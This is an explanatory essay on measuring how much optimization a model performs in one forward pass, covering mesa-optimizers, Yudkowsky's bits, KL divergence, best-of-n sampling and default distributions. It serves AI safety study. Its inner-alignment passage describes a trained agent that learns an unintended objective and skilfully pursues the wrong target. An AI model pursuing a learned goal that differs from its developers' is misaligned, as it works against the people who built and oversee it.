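# Measuring how much optimization a model performs in one step

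## What would it mean to measure optimization in one step of a model?

Optimization is the search for options that score well on some objective. For example, a learning algorithm trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its errors on the training data become small. When the trained network answers a question or picks a chess move, it may itself search by comparing several options internally and keeping the best one, or it may only retrieve and combine what training stored in its weights. The two can look identical from outside. Researchers in AI safety would like to tell them apart, and a measure would also quantify the amount of search.

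### Forward passes, tokens and steps

A convenient step to measure is the forward pass, a single run of a network from its input through all its layers to its output. In each pass, a language model produces one token (a word or fragment of a word), which is added to the text that the next pass takes as input. A network that plays a game or steers a robot may produce one action per pass instead.

A practical reason for drawing the line at one pass is that search that fits inside it leaves no text to inspect. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat each token as a point at which a person can reasonably hope to read what the model is doing. The activations, the intermediate numbers inside a pass, can't be read this way. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, results from the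 later layers reach the earlier layers only through a token.

A layer would be a smaller unit, but people disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalization operation is a separate layer or part of an existing one, and whether an attention layer, which combines information from many tokens, is "deeper" than a linear one. An action in an environment would usually be a larger unit. A language model that works as an agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts once, so a count per action includes search from many forward passes, some of it in plain text. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI alignment company Conjecture, similarly distinguishes an optimizer inside one forward pass from one that forms across several passes, with earlier passes leaving information in their output tokens for later ones to use.

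*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses newer architectures that send hidden states from one step to the next, either alongside tokens or instead of them. In one of these, the full-bandwidth transformer, hidden computation can continue through the whole context window, which is all the text a model can take in at once. Measuring a single step would then cover only a small part of the computation that nobody can read.

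### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. The definition concerns the algorithm inside the system, so behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search of its own; the person who designed it did the searching.

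A trained network that is itself an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that produced it is the base optimizer. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network, running a certain type of algorithm, and does not imply a second agent inside the weights. The base objective is the one programmers specify, such as the reward in a game. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion the trained network ended up using because it worked well in training, without anyone specifying it.

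Hubinger and colleagues cared where the search happens because of two safety worries. One is that a powerful search procedure could arise in a system whose programmers never intended it, and could lead the system to extreme actions. The other, which they named the inner alignment problem, is that the mesa-objective may differ from the base objective. They imagine an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects. A network with no search inside can also go wrong in an unfamiliar maze, but a network that searches can find new and effective routes to the wrong target.

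The 2019 paper dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the idea to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, use the word more narrowly, for a learned process within the forward pass that first constructs an objective and then solves it. A measure would have to account for these different uses. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one.

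### Where training puts the search

Search can happen during training or while the trained network runs, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of how it might be divided between the two. They measure optimization power in bits, one for each time an optimizer halves the space of options. Narrowing 1,024 possible policies to one takes ten halvings, or ten bits. They assume that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the learned algorithm.

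Suppose an environment has *N* instances, each of which demands a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits to spend. To produce a learned algorithm that can do *x* bits of search per instance costs *c*(*x*) of those bits, and training spreads what remains evenly over the *N* instances as ready-made tuning. The learned algorithm, by contrast, can direct all of its *x* bits at the one instance in front of it. Each instance therefore receives a total of

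(*P* − *c*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this total largest. If *c* is a smooth curve that gets steeper, the best *x* is the point at which one more bit of run-time search costs exactly *N* bits of training. Numbers chosen purely for illustration make the effect visible. Let *P* be 1,000 and *c*(*x*) be *x*². With two instances the best *x* is 1, and tuning supplies 499.5 of the 500.5 bits that each instance gets. With forty instances the best *x* is 20. Tuning then supplies 15 bits per instance and search 20, a total of 35, where tuning alone would have given 25.

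So the more varied the environment, the greater the advantage of learning a search procedure. The paper describes this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, and at least two of them are doubtful. One is that the cost *c*(*x*) does not depend on *N*, because optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. In practice, good search relies on knowledge of the domain, such as which options are worth trying and what they lead to, and a more varied environment requires more such knowledge. The other is that we can count the halvings gradient descent performs, and it is unclear how to do this for a space of continuous weights. For a single forward pass, a limit mentioned in a footnote may matter more than either problem. The learned algorithm has limited computing power, so *x* has a ceiling however large *N* becomes.

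Conjecture calls optimization in these two places direct and amortized. A direct optimizer works out a solution for each new problem, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer applies a learned mapping from problems to solutions. *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* says that when a system repeatedly solves similar problems, learned predictions of the solution can be many orders of magnitude faster. This speedup depends on regularities that the system can learn. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* allows that training could still favour a real search process in domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, because no method that uses less compute competes with it.

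### Four quantities under one name

A measure of "optimization per step" could describe how good the result is, how much computation the step used, how much of that computation was search, or what objective the search served. People often interpret a proposed measure of one of these as if it measured another.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, measures the quality of a result in bits, by how improbable it is that a random choice would do as well. He warns against rating a system's intelligence by its memory and processing power, and would instead divide its optimization power by those resources. Equally good results can take very different amounts of computation. A chess program with a stored table of endgames finds a perfect move with one lookup, while a program that explores every continuation may need billions of evaluations to find the same move.

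A model can compute without searching. An image classifier does a lot of arithmetic to produce a label, but Hubinger and colleagues do not, in general, regard it as an optimizer. Some cases are less clear. An attention layer assigns weights to many earlier tokens and passes on a blend dominated by the heavily weighted ones, which could loosely be called a search. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that Hubinger and colleagues' definition is too narrow. It covers selection, in which a process tries out options and gets feedback on each, but leaves out control, in which a system such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile steers towards an outcome and only ever takes one path. Demski thinks a control system can be powerful and badly misaligned without doing any search. A measure of search would correctly give such a system a score near zero, but that score would not show that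 the system is safe.

A count of operations also doesn't show what a model's objective is. In the maze example, an agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things could perform the same number of operations. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) points out that a program for solving linear optimization problems searches hard, but connecting its output to an environment gives no reason to expect it to push that environment in any particular direction. A simple agent that learns a table of rewarding actions does come to push its environment in one direction, even though it runs no internal search.

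### Entropy, KL divergence and shortest programs

Three mathematical ideas recur in attempts to measure these quantities. The first is entropy, the uncertainty in a probability distribution, usually measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. A coin that lands tails nine times out of ten has the same entropy, so entropy doesn't indicate which result anyone wanted.

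KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For each outcome one takes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, and then averages these using the probabilities of the first distribution. If a fair coin is the default and some intervention makes heads come up 90% of the time, the divergence of the new distribution from the default is

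0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The order matters. Start from the fair coin and measure its departure from the biased one, and the answer is about 0.74 bits.

Both ideas need probabilities. The third applies to a single object, such as a string of symbols, and measures the length of the shortest program that prints it, called the object's Kolmogorov complexity. In Python, 18 characters are enough to print a million zeros. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand such records can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the record. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by no more than a fixed amount that does not depend on the object. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short program that runs for a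 century counts the same as one that finishes at once. Other measures, such as logical depth, take running time into account.

### Four machines

An invented example makes it easier to compare measures. A machine receives one of 1,024 inputs and must output the best of 1,024 candidates in one step. Naming a candidate takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The Searcher contains a function *f* that scores a candidate for a given input. By assumption, the only way to find the best candidate is to score them all. Scoring with a cryptographic hash of the input and the candidate together would come close to this in practice. The Searcher scores all 1,024 candidates and outputs the one with the highest score.

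The Table, a simple example of amortized optimization, gives the same answers for *f* but stores them in advance, as 1,024 answers of 10 bits each, or 10,240 bits in total. In each step it reads one entry. Before the first step, whoever filled the Table had to score every candidate for every input, which took 1,048,576 evaluations of *f*.

The Shortcut has a different task, with a function *g* whose best candidate follows directly from the input. For example, *g* might be highest for the candidate with the same number as the input. The machine copies the number and stops. The Wasteful Shortcut also copies the number, then scores all 1,024 candidates under *g* and discards the scores.

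| Machine | Function | Candidates scored in one step | Where the output comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | *f* | 1,024 | the highest score |
| Table | *f* | 0 | a stored entry |
| Shortcut | *g* | 0 | the input itself |
| Wasteful Shortcut | *g* | 1,024 | the input itself |

All four machines always output the best candidate. The Searcher is an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. They also state that a model that learns a separate answer for every input will never be a mesa-optimizer, which rules out the Table. The Wasteful Shortcut is hard to classify under this definition because it goes through a space of options and scores them on an explicit objective, but its output would be the same if an engineer deleted that part of the program.

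The Searcher and the Wasteful Shortcut perform the same number of evaluations, but an intervention can distinguish them. If we reverse the sign of every score, the Searcher outputs the worst candidate, while the Wasteful Shortcut's output stays the same. An internal change also distinguishes the Searcher from the Table, which no test of inputs and outputs can do. If we replace *f* with another function, the Searcher outputs the new best candidate at the next step, but the Table keeps giving the old answers until someone rebuilds it with another 1,048,576 evaluations.

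## How many bits of optimization does a good outcome show?

A system's results are easier to observe than its workings, and the best-known measure of optimization uses only the results. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure the size of any part of the outcome space. If there are finitely many outcomes, size can be measured by counting. The number of bits is then the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives the example of the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the result shows 2 bits of optimization. The best outcome would show 3 bits and the worst would show none.

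Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. The general version uses a default distribution, the probabilities that outcomes would have had if the system had not acted:

bits(*x*) = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as *x*).

A score of two bits means that there was a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well by default. Because the score is a logarithm, the scores of independent achievements add. If one had a default chance of 1/8 and another of 1/4, the chance of both was 1/32, which gives 3 + 2 = 5 bits. An action with several possible results gets the average of their scores, weighted by probability. For example, an action that leads half the time to the best of eight equally likely outcomes and half the time to the fourth best earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits. The measure also works for continuous outcomes, with few exceptions. A discussion of Altair's *draft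 introduction to optimization* (2023) considers numbers between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Any particular number has probability zero, but the range below it does not, so every score is finite except at exactly 0.

Yudkowsky interprets the bits as a measure of how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if they assumed there was no optimizer. He takes a high score as strong evidence that there was one. A commenter on his post objected that this resembles a common misreading of p-values, because the strength of the evidence also depends on what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. A low positive score can also occur without any optimization. A machine that picks one of 1,024 ranked candidates at random scores about 1.44 bits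 on average, because every outcome except the worst gets some credit.

The four machines from the earlier example all output the best of 1,024 candidates. If the default is a random candidate, the chance of doing as well by default is 1/1,024, so the Searcher, the Table, the Shortcut and the Wasteful Shortcut all get 10 bits. The scores that the Wasteful Shortcut computes and discards make no difference. No machine could get more than 10 bits on this task, however it works. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads. It can get only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere to power its checks that the coin is gone.

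Yudkowsky recognized that the number of bits depends on whose work one counts. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote the program once, while the program had to optimize each game separately. The same distinction applies to the Table. Someone did all the searching once, when filling it, but every lookup adds another 10 bits to its total. Over all 1,024 inputs, that total is 10,240 bits, exactly as many as the Table stores. The Searcher reaches the same total but stores only *f* and a loop.

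### Trying to use utilities

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes counts as 0.58 bits of optimization whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A utility function includes this information by assigning a number to each outcome, but its unit and zero point are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding 90 to all of them, leaves the preferences unchanged, so it shouldn't change a measure of optimization either.

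Alex Altair, who studies the theory of optimization, ran into this problem in 2012 when he tried to define optimization power as the rate of change of expected utility divided by its current value. For a single action, this is the gain in expected utility divided by the starting value. An action that raises expected utility from 10 to 20 scores 1. If we add 90 to every utility, the same action raises it from 100 to 110 and scores 0.1.

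MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring each utility relative to the worst outcome and calculating what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This removes the arbitrary units but makes the score depend on outcomes that never happen. Take three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2. The best accounts for two thirds of the total, which gives 0.58 bits. If we add an impossible outcome worth −1,000, the best outcome earns 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that such an addition can push the score arbitrarily low, but as the added outcome gets worse, their formula in fact approaches Yudkowsky's original measure, which ignores the sizes of the utilities.

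The researcher John Wentworth took a different route, posting as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable things and long ones to improbable things: something with probability *P* takes −log₂ *P* bits. Wentworth's idea is to turn the utility function into a set of probabilities, and then to see optimization as making the world cheap to describe. Let the model's probability for each outcome be proportional to 2 to the power of its utility *u*. The description length of an outcome *x* is then

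*L*(*x*) = log₂ *Z* − *u*(*x*),

where *Z* is the sum of 2 to the power *u* over all outcomes. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, *Z* is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Each unit of utility saves one bit, so whoever maximizes expected utility also minimizes expected description length. Wentworth's illustration is a builder who wants a house. A code designed for a world with a house in it needs more bits to describe a pile of lumber, and the builder's work shortens the description.

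The expected description length is the sum of the entropy of the actual outcomes and the KL divergence of their distribution from the model. An optimizer can therefore reduce it by making the world more predictable or by making the world look more like the model. In this view, a utility function describes the world that the optimizer is trying to bring about.

The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't give a unit of optimization, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel showed. Its bits are units of utility. Since log₂ *Z* is the same for every action, the number of bits by which one action beats another is just the difference in expected utility. Multiplying all the utilities by ten makes the three lengths above differ by ten bits instead of one, without changing anyone's preferences. Wentworth had noted this free scale factor himself.

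### Six conditions and what they leave

A few months later, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It would compare the default distribution with the distribution that an action produces, given a utility function, and would meet six conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
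3. So does adding a constant to all of them.
4. An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. A random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

The last condition makes it possible to assign bits to single outcomes and then average them, as in Shannon's information theory. The measure was also informally meant to be "interesting and not weird", and in particular not to just repeat expected utility.

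Two researchers proved that a measure meets all six conditions exactly when it is the expected value of some version of the utility function, shifted so that the default scores zero and scaled by a continuous rule. For example, one could divide the gain in expected utility by the gap between two fixed outcomes, much as the Celsius scale is built on the gap between freezing and boiling water. The conditions are more restrictive than they appear, but the proof doesn't exclude a scaling rule that depends on the default in some informative way, and the researchers called the proof only moderately strong evidence.

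Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth conditions and fails the others. In one example, three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome. The other gives the worst or the best outcome with equal probability.

| | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's bits |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Coin flip between worst and best | 2 | 0.79 |

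The coin flip has lower expected utility than both the certain outcome and the default, which averages 2.33. It still scores more bits, because the best outcome scores 1.58 bits and half of that is 0.79, more than the certain outcome's 0.58. The measure can also change abruptly. If the utility of the middle outcome rises gradually to 4, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 bits until the two tie, then drops to 0.58.

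How serious this problem is depends on what one thinks optimization is. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who knows the utility function should rank whole plans by expected utility and find what fraction of possible plans do at least as well as the chosen one. This method ranks the certain outcome above the coin flip, but it requires a default distribution over plans. Altair holds that optimization only means moving up an ordering. An agent needs utilities if it has to choose between gambles, but natural selection and gradient descent move things up an ordering without weighing gambles.

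*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) tests this view using what Altair calls absolute optimization, the number of bits needed to describe how far up the ordering a state is. One can get a default by running a reference agent, such as one that does nothing, in the same environment. When outcomes are uncertain, an ordering alone doesn't determine whether an even chance of the best and third-best states is better than some mixture of the second and fourth. Averaging the bits would settle this, but it treats them as a reward, so the best optimizer is just the one that collects the most reward.

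Adding up bits over time also causes problems. Altair thinks one should never do it, because only the quality of the final state matters. In an example from the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight positions scores 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and runs the machine again, the total rises to 6 bits, though the machine hasn't become a stronger solver. Scoring each step separately avoids this, but only if each step has an outcome one can rank, and a single token in the middle of a sentence often doesn't.

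### The least change that would have done as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the foundations of AI alignment, suggested dropping the sixth condition. He first uses KL divergence to measure how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action's. Changes that weren't needed for that result don't add to the score. When expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back up to the default.

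In the three-outcome example above, getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3. The distribution closest to the default that does at least this well gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the divergence is 0.14 bits. The coin flip scores −0.02 bits, so the two are now in the right order. The 0.14 bits are much less than Yudkowsky's 0.58 because an average utility of 3 can be reached without making the middle outcome certain.

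Garrabrant's measure meets the first five conditions, but its scores depend on the direction of the divergence. It uses the divergence of the default from the new distribution, which is infinite when the new distribution gives zero probability to something possible under the default. The four machines always output the best candidate, so all four score infinity. If a machine instead finds the best candidate 99% of the time, and all other candidates are equally worthless, it scores about 6.6 bits, roughly the logarithm of 100. Every tenfold cut in the failure rate adds another 3.3 bits. For reliable systems, the measure therefore depends mostly on how rarely they fail and hardly at all on how small a target they hit. Taking the divergence in the opposite direction gives the four machines 10 bits each, as Yudkowsky's measure does. The penalty for wasted change doesn't apply to the Wasteful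 Shortcut in either direction, because its waste is all internal.

### Bits per token

For language models, KL divergence has a practical advantage: one can compute it separately for each forward pass. Suppose that developers take a reference model and tune it further, for instance to give more helpful answers. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence of the tuned model from the reference model splits into one term per token:

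total KL = sum over positions of the average KL between the two next-token distributions,

where the average runs over texts that the tuned model writes. If the reference model would choose between "yes" and "no" with equal probability at some point in an answer, and the tuned model says "yes" 90% of the time, that token contributes 0.53 bits, as in the example of the biased coin. If the models agree everywhere else, the whole answer has a divergence of 0.53 bits.

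Per-token KL divergence from the reference model shows where tuning changed the model's behaviour, rather than where the model searches. A model tuned to open every answer with a greeting that the reference model used once in 1,024 answers shows 10 bits at the greeting, though it needs no search to produce it. A model that searches hard at every token, and already did so before tuning, shows zero bits. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish improvement from any other change, but success does require a minimum divergence. If the reference model hits a target with probability 1/1,024, a tuned model that always hits it must diverge from the reference by at least 10 bits. Those bits could all come from one token, or from ten tokens with one bit each.

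### Best of 1,024

Best-of-*n* sampling is a form of search simple enough to let us compare all these quantities. A language model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, a second model assigns each a reward, and the user receives the answer with the highest reward. With *n* = 1,024, this takes 1,024 evaluations, as many as the Searcher performs, but each candidate is a complete answer that requires many forward passes.

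Suppose no two answers tie. An answer that beats a fraction *F* of the reference model's answers becomes *n* × *F*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The average logarithm of this factor is the KL divergence, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* in natural units. For *n* = 1,024, this is 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93, or about 8.6 bits. Yudkowsky's measure instead averages the negative logarithm of the default chance of doing at least as well, which gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,024 = 7.51 in natural units, or about 10.8 bits.

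| System | Candidates scored | Yudkowsky's bits | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| Table | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wasteful Shortcut | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 1,024 | 10.8 | 8.6 |

The last row differs because sampling involves luck. About 37% of the time, none of the 1,024 answers falls in the top 1/1,024 of what the model could write, and occasionally one ranks far above that threshold. Yudkowsky's measure has no upper limit here, so lucky draws can score very high. It also gives a single random answer 1.44 bits on average, while the KL divergence is zero.

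*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that the common KL formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a prompt has two equally likely answers with different rewards, the better one is almost certain to appear among 1,024 samples. The true divergence is then about 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.6. A researcher who calculates the number of bits from *n* alone can therefore badly overestimate how far the search shifted the model's outputs.

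The number of bits is an unreliable guide to how much search produced an outcome. In best-of-*n* sampling, each doubling of *n* adds only about one bit, so 2,048 evaluations give 9.6 bits, and a small error in the bits becomes a large error in the number of evaluations. There may also have been no search at all. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* reports that, with a suitable transformation of the reward, a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback learns essentially the same distribution of answers as best-of-*n* sampling. A tuned model could thus produce nearly the same answers from a single sample, with the same divergence from the reference. The tuned model corresponds to the Table, and best-of-*n* sampling to the Searcher.

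The same paper finds that best-of-*n* comes close to the best possible trade-off between beating the reference model and diverging from it. In Garrabrant's terms, it wastes very little of the disturbance. But the ranking comes from a reward model, which only approximates what people want, and *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* stresses that the method depends critically on the reward model's quality. The 10.8 bits measure success by the reward model's standard, so if it scores long answers higher than correct ones, they measure selection for length.

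### Bits get lost on the way to the world

A model's token matters because of its effects, such as a program that runs, a trade, or a reply that changes someone's mind. In 2022 Wentworth proved that the number of bits of optimization, measured as KL divergence from a reference distribution, can't grow along a chain of such effects.

The setup compares two worlds that differ only in the optimizer's output. Everything after the output works the same way in both, so the joint divergence of the output and its first effect equals the divergence of the output alone. The joint divergence also equals the divergence of the effect plus a remainder that can't be negative. The effect therefore has at most as many bits as the output. The same reasoning applies to every later effect.

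This is useful for a per-step measure because the divergence at the output token is an upper bound on the optimization that the token can apply to anything further away. The discussion of the theorem gives the example of a game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second, so a player makes 36 million binary choices in an hour. Any outcome that perfect play can guarantee must therefore have a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 when the buttons are pressed at random.

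Another reader pointed out that this assumes a game receives random button presses when the player walks away, whereas most games register no input. If no input is the reference, any key press has infinite divergence and the ceiling disappears. The number of bits is also a poor measure of how large the consequences are. In one commenter's example, a few lines of code sent to a server could start a superintelligence that reshapes everything, even though the code contains relatively few bits. Wentworth agreed, adding that the sender couldn't choose the superintelligence's aims without using more bits. A ceiling on bits therefore limits how precisely a step can steer the world, but a step with few bits can still do enormous damage.

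### Which default?

All these measures need a default distribution, and different choices give very different numbers. Wentworth lists several for a trained network, including uniformly random outputs and the outputs of the same network before training. For a system with an explicit search loop, one could use the first options it tries. Each of the four machines scores 10 bits against a random candidate, 1 bit against an older version that found the best candidate half the time, and 0 bits against an identical copy.

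Simply counting outcomes is clearly a bad measure, because padding the list with absurd outcomes inflates the score. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed adding a huge number of ways of breaking the laws of physics, all ranked below the actual outcome, which would make anything look like a superb optimizer. Using default probabilities solves this, because the absurd outcomes get a probability of practically zero. If we add 1,024 impossible candidates to the machines' task, the score from counting is 11 bits, while the score from probabilities stays at 10.

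A harder objection is that probabilities describe what an observer believes, while optimization is supposed to be a fact about the system. An observer who knows everything about a tidying robot isn't surprised when the room ends up tidy, so the robot's optimization power might seem to vanish as the observer learns more. The reply in that discussion was that the default concerns a room without the robot. If such a room would be tidy with a probability of 1/2,048, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it, however well the observer understands the robot. Greater confidence that the room would have stayed untidy raises the score. An experimenter can also make the comparison without imagining a different world, by recording what happens in a messy room with the robot, restoring the mess, and recording what happens without it.

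This answer works well for a robot that someone can carry out of the room, but less well when the outcome depends heavily on the environment. Another commenter observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If one button delivers a taco and the button next to it delivers the best possible world, pressing the second counts as vastly more bits of optimization, even though the finger movement is the same. The commenter concluded that finding the right default is the entire problem, because the default already has to include everything that makes some goals harder than others.

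Abram Demski, who drew the distinction between selection and control, raises the related objection that Yudkowsky's measure can check an agent one has already found but is not a way of finding agents. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any single turn but can predict the arrival. To measure the friend's optimization power, one might take random turns as the default. But Yudkowsky actually believes the car will reach the airport whichever way it turns, because a competent driver is at the wheel. To construct the default, he has to forget the driver and keep everything else he knows about the city, which requires having already identified the driver as the agent. Demski proposes instead that an observer sees a system as optimizing for a goal if the observer, pursuing the same goal, would copy the system's choice.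 This works with the observer's actual beliefs, but the basic answer is yes or no instead of a number of bits.

Half of Demski's problem goes away for a neural network, because engineers know where the network is and can replace it with another one or with random outputs. But they don't know which part of the network, if any, does the searching, and a measure of search would need to isolate that part's contribution.

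A more informed default can separate some of the machines. Yudkowsky remarks that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, because they find these without noticeable effort. Someone who knows that *g* is highest for the candidate with the input's own number would give that candidate a high default probability, and both Shortcuts would then drop to almost zero bits. No such trick exists for *f*, so the Searcher and the Table both keep their 10 bits.

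### Power and effort

A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks in which a machine must output ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code can solve the first task almost instantly, while the second takes much more of what people usually mean by intelligence.

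Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the solution at once. A machine that had to try strings at random, with a tester that only answered pass or fail, would find it harder than the song. He would keep the simple measure and build a more complicated notion of "impressiveness" on top of it. This is a sound defence of the measure, because bits were meant to describe only how small the target is. But someone who wants to know whether a network searches within a step needs to distinguish seeing a solution at once from having to search for it, and the measure doesn't do that. The Shortcut is a smaller example of the same problem as the string of zeros, because it hits a target of one in 1,024 by copying a number.

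Years later, a commenter admitted to having confused what they called power and effort when using the measure. Power is what other people notice when a mind affects the world. Effort is how much work the search takes, for example the number of rounds times the work in each, and it depends heavily on the search method.

Wentworth defended a closer connection between bits and difficulty. A commenter had described a world of 100 bits in which someone likes three quarters of all possible states. Satisfying this person narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however much they care. Wentworth considered this the right result, since a target that large is easy to hit. The commenter then imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. If every arrangement with at most one rock per hole is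 equally likely by default, fulfilling either wish takes about 44 bits of optimization, but the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth answered that lifting uses up energy that could have served other purposes, and that a complete account would include those losses elsewhere in the world. That may be true in principle, but it means we can't measure the effort from the positions of the rocks alone. A forward pass has the same problem, because its output contains no record of the energy or arithmetic used to produce it.

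*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) bases a theory of decisions on measuring the effort of finding a good action in terms of information. This is reasonable for a system that draws options at random and tests them, since each further bit takes about twice as many tries. It fails for the Table, which needs only one lookup to produce its 10 bits per answer.

One could also divide the unadjusted bits by the resources used, as Yudkowsky proposed. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if resources are ignored, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. The Searcher gets 10 bits from 1,024 evaluations, or just under 0.01 bits per evaluation. The Table looks infinitely efficient if one counts only the evaluations in the step itself. If one includes the 1,048,576 evaluations used to fill it and uses each entry once, the Table's rate equals the Searcher's,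 and it improves with every further use. The Wasteful Shortcut also gets 10 bits and performs 1,024 evaluations, so it has the same rate, although none of its evaluations contributed to the answer.

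## Can behaviour alone show that a system is optimizing?

A single good outcome is weak evidence that a system is optimizing, because it could also result from luck, a stored answer or an easy task. Several researchers have therefore proposed testing the system across many situations, by disturbing it, moving it to new surroundings, or checking whether a goal predicts its choices better than a list of habits does. Most of these tests treat the system as a black box, which is convenient for neural networks because their internals are hard to interpret.

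### Recovering from disturbances

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce an error function. If someone overwrites the estimate with 1.9 mid-run, the program still arrives at 1.414, whereas most software would crash or print a wrong answer after such a change. Flint writes that any number would work in place of 1.9, but a negative one would lead this program to −1.414, so its basin of attraction doesn't include every number.

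In this account, optimization comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of disturbance a system withstands. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, unless a barrier stops it. Adding a robot designed to keep the ball at the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Bouncing billiard balls withstand no disturbance, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Nobody has a natural unit for this robustness. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* points out that a shift in a particle's position and a change in its momentum are not directly comparable.

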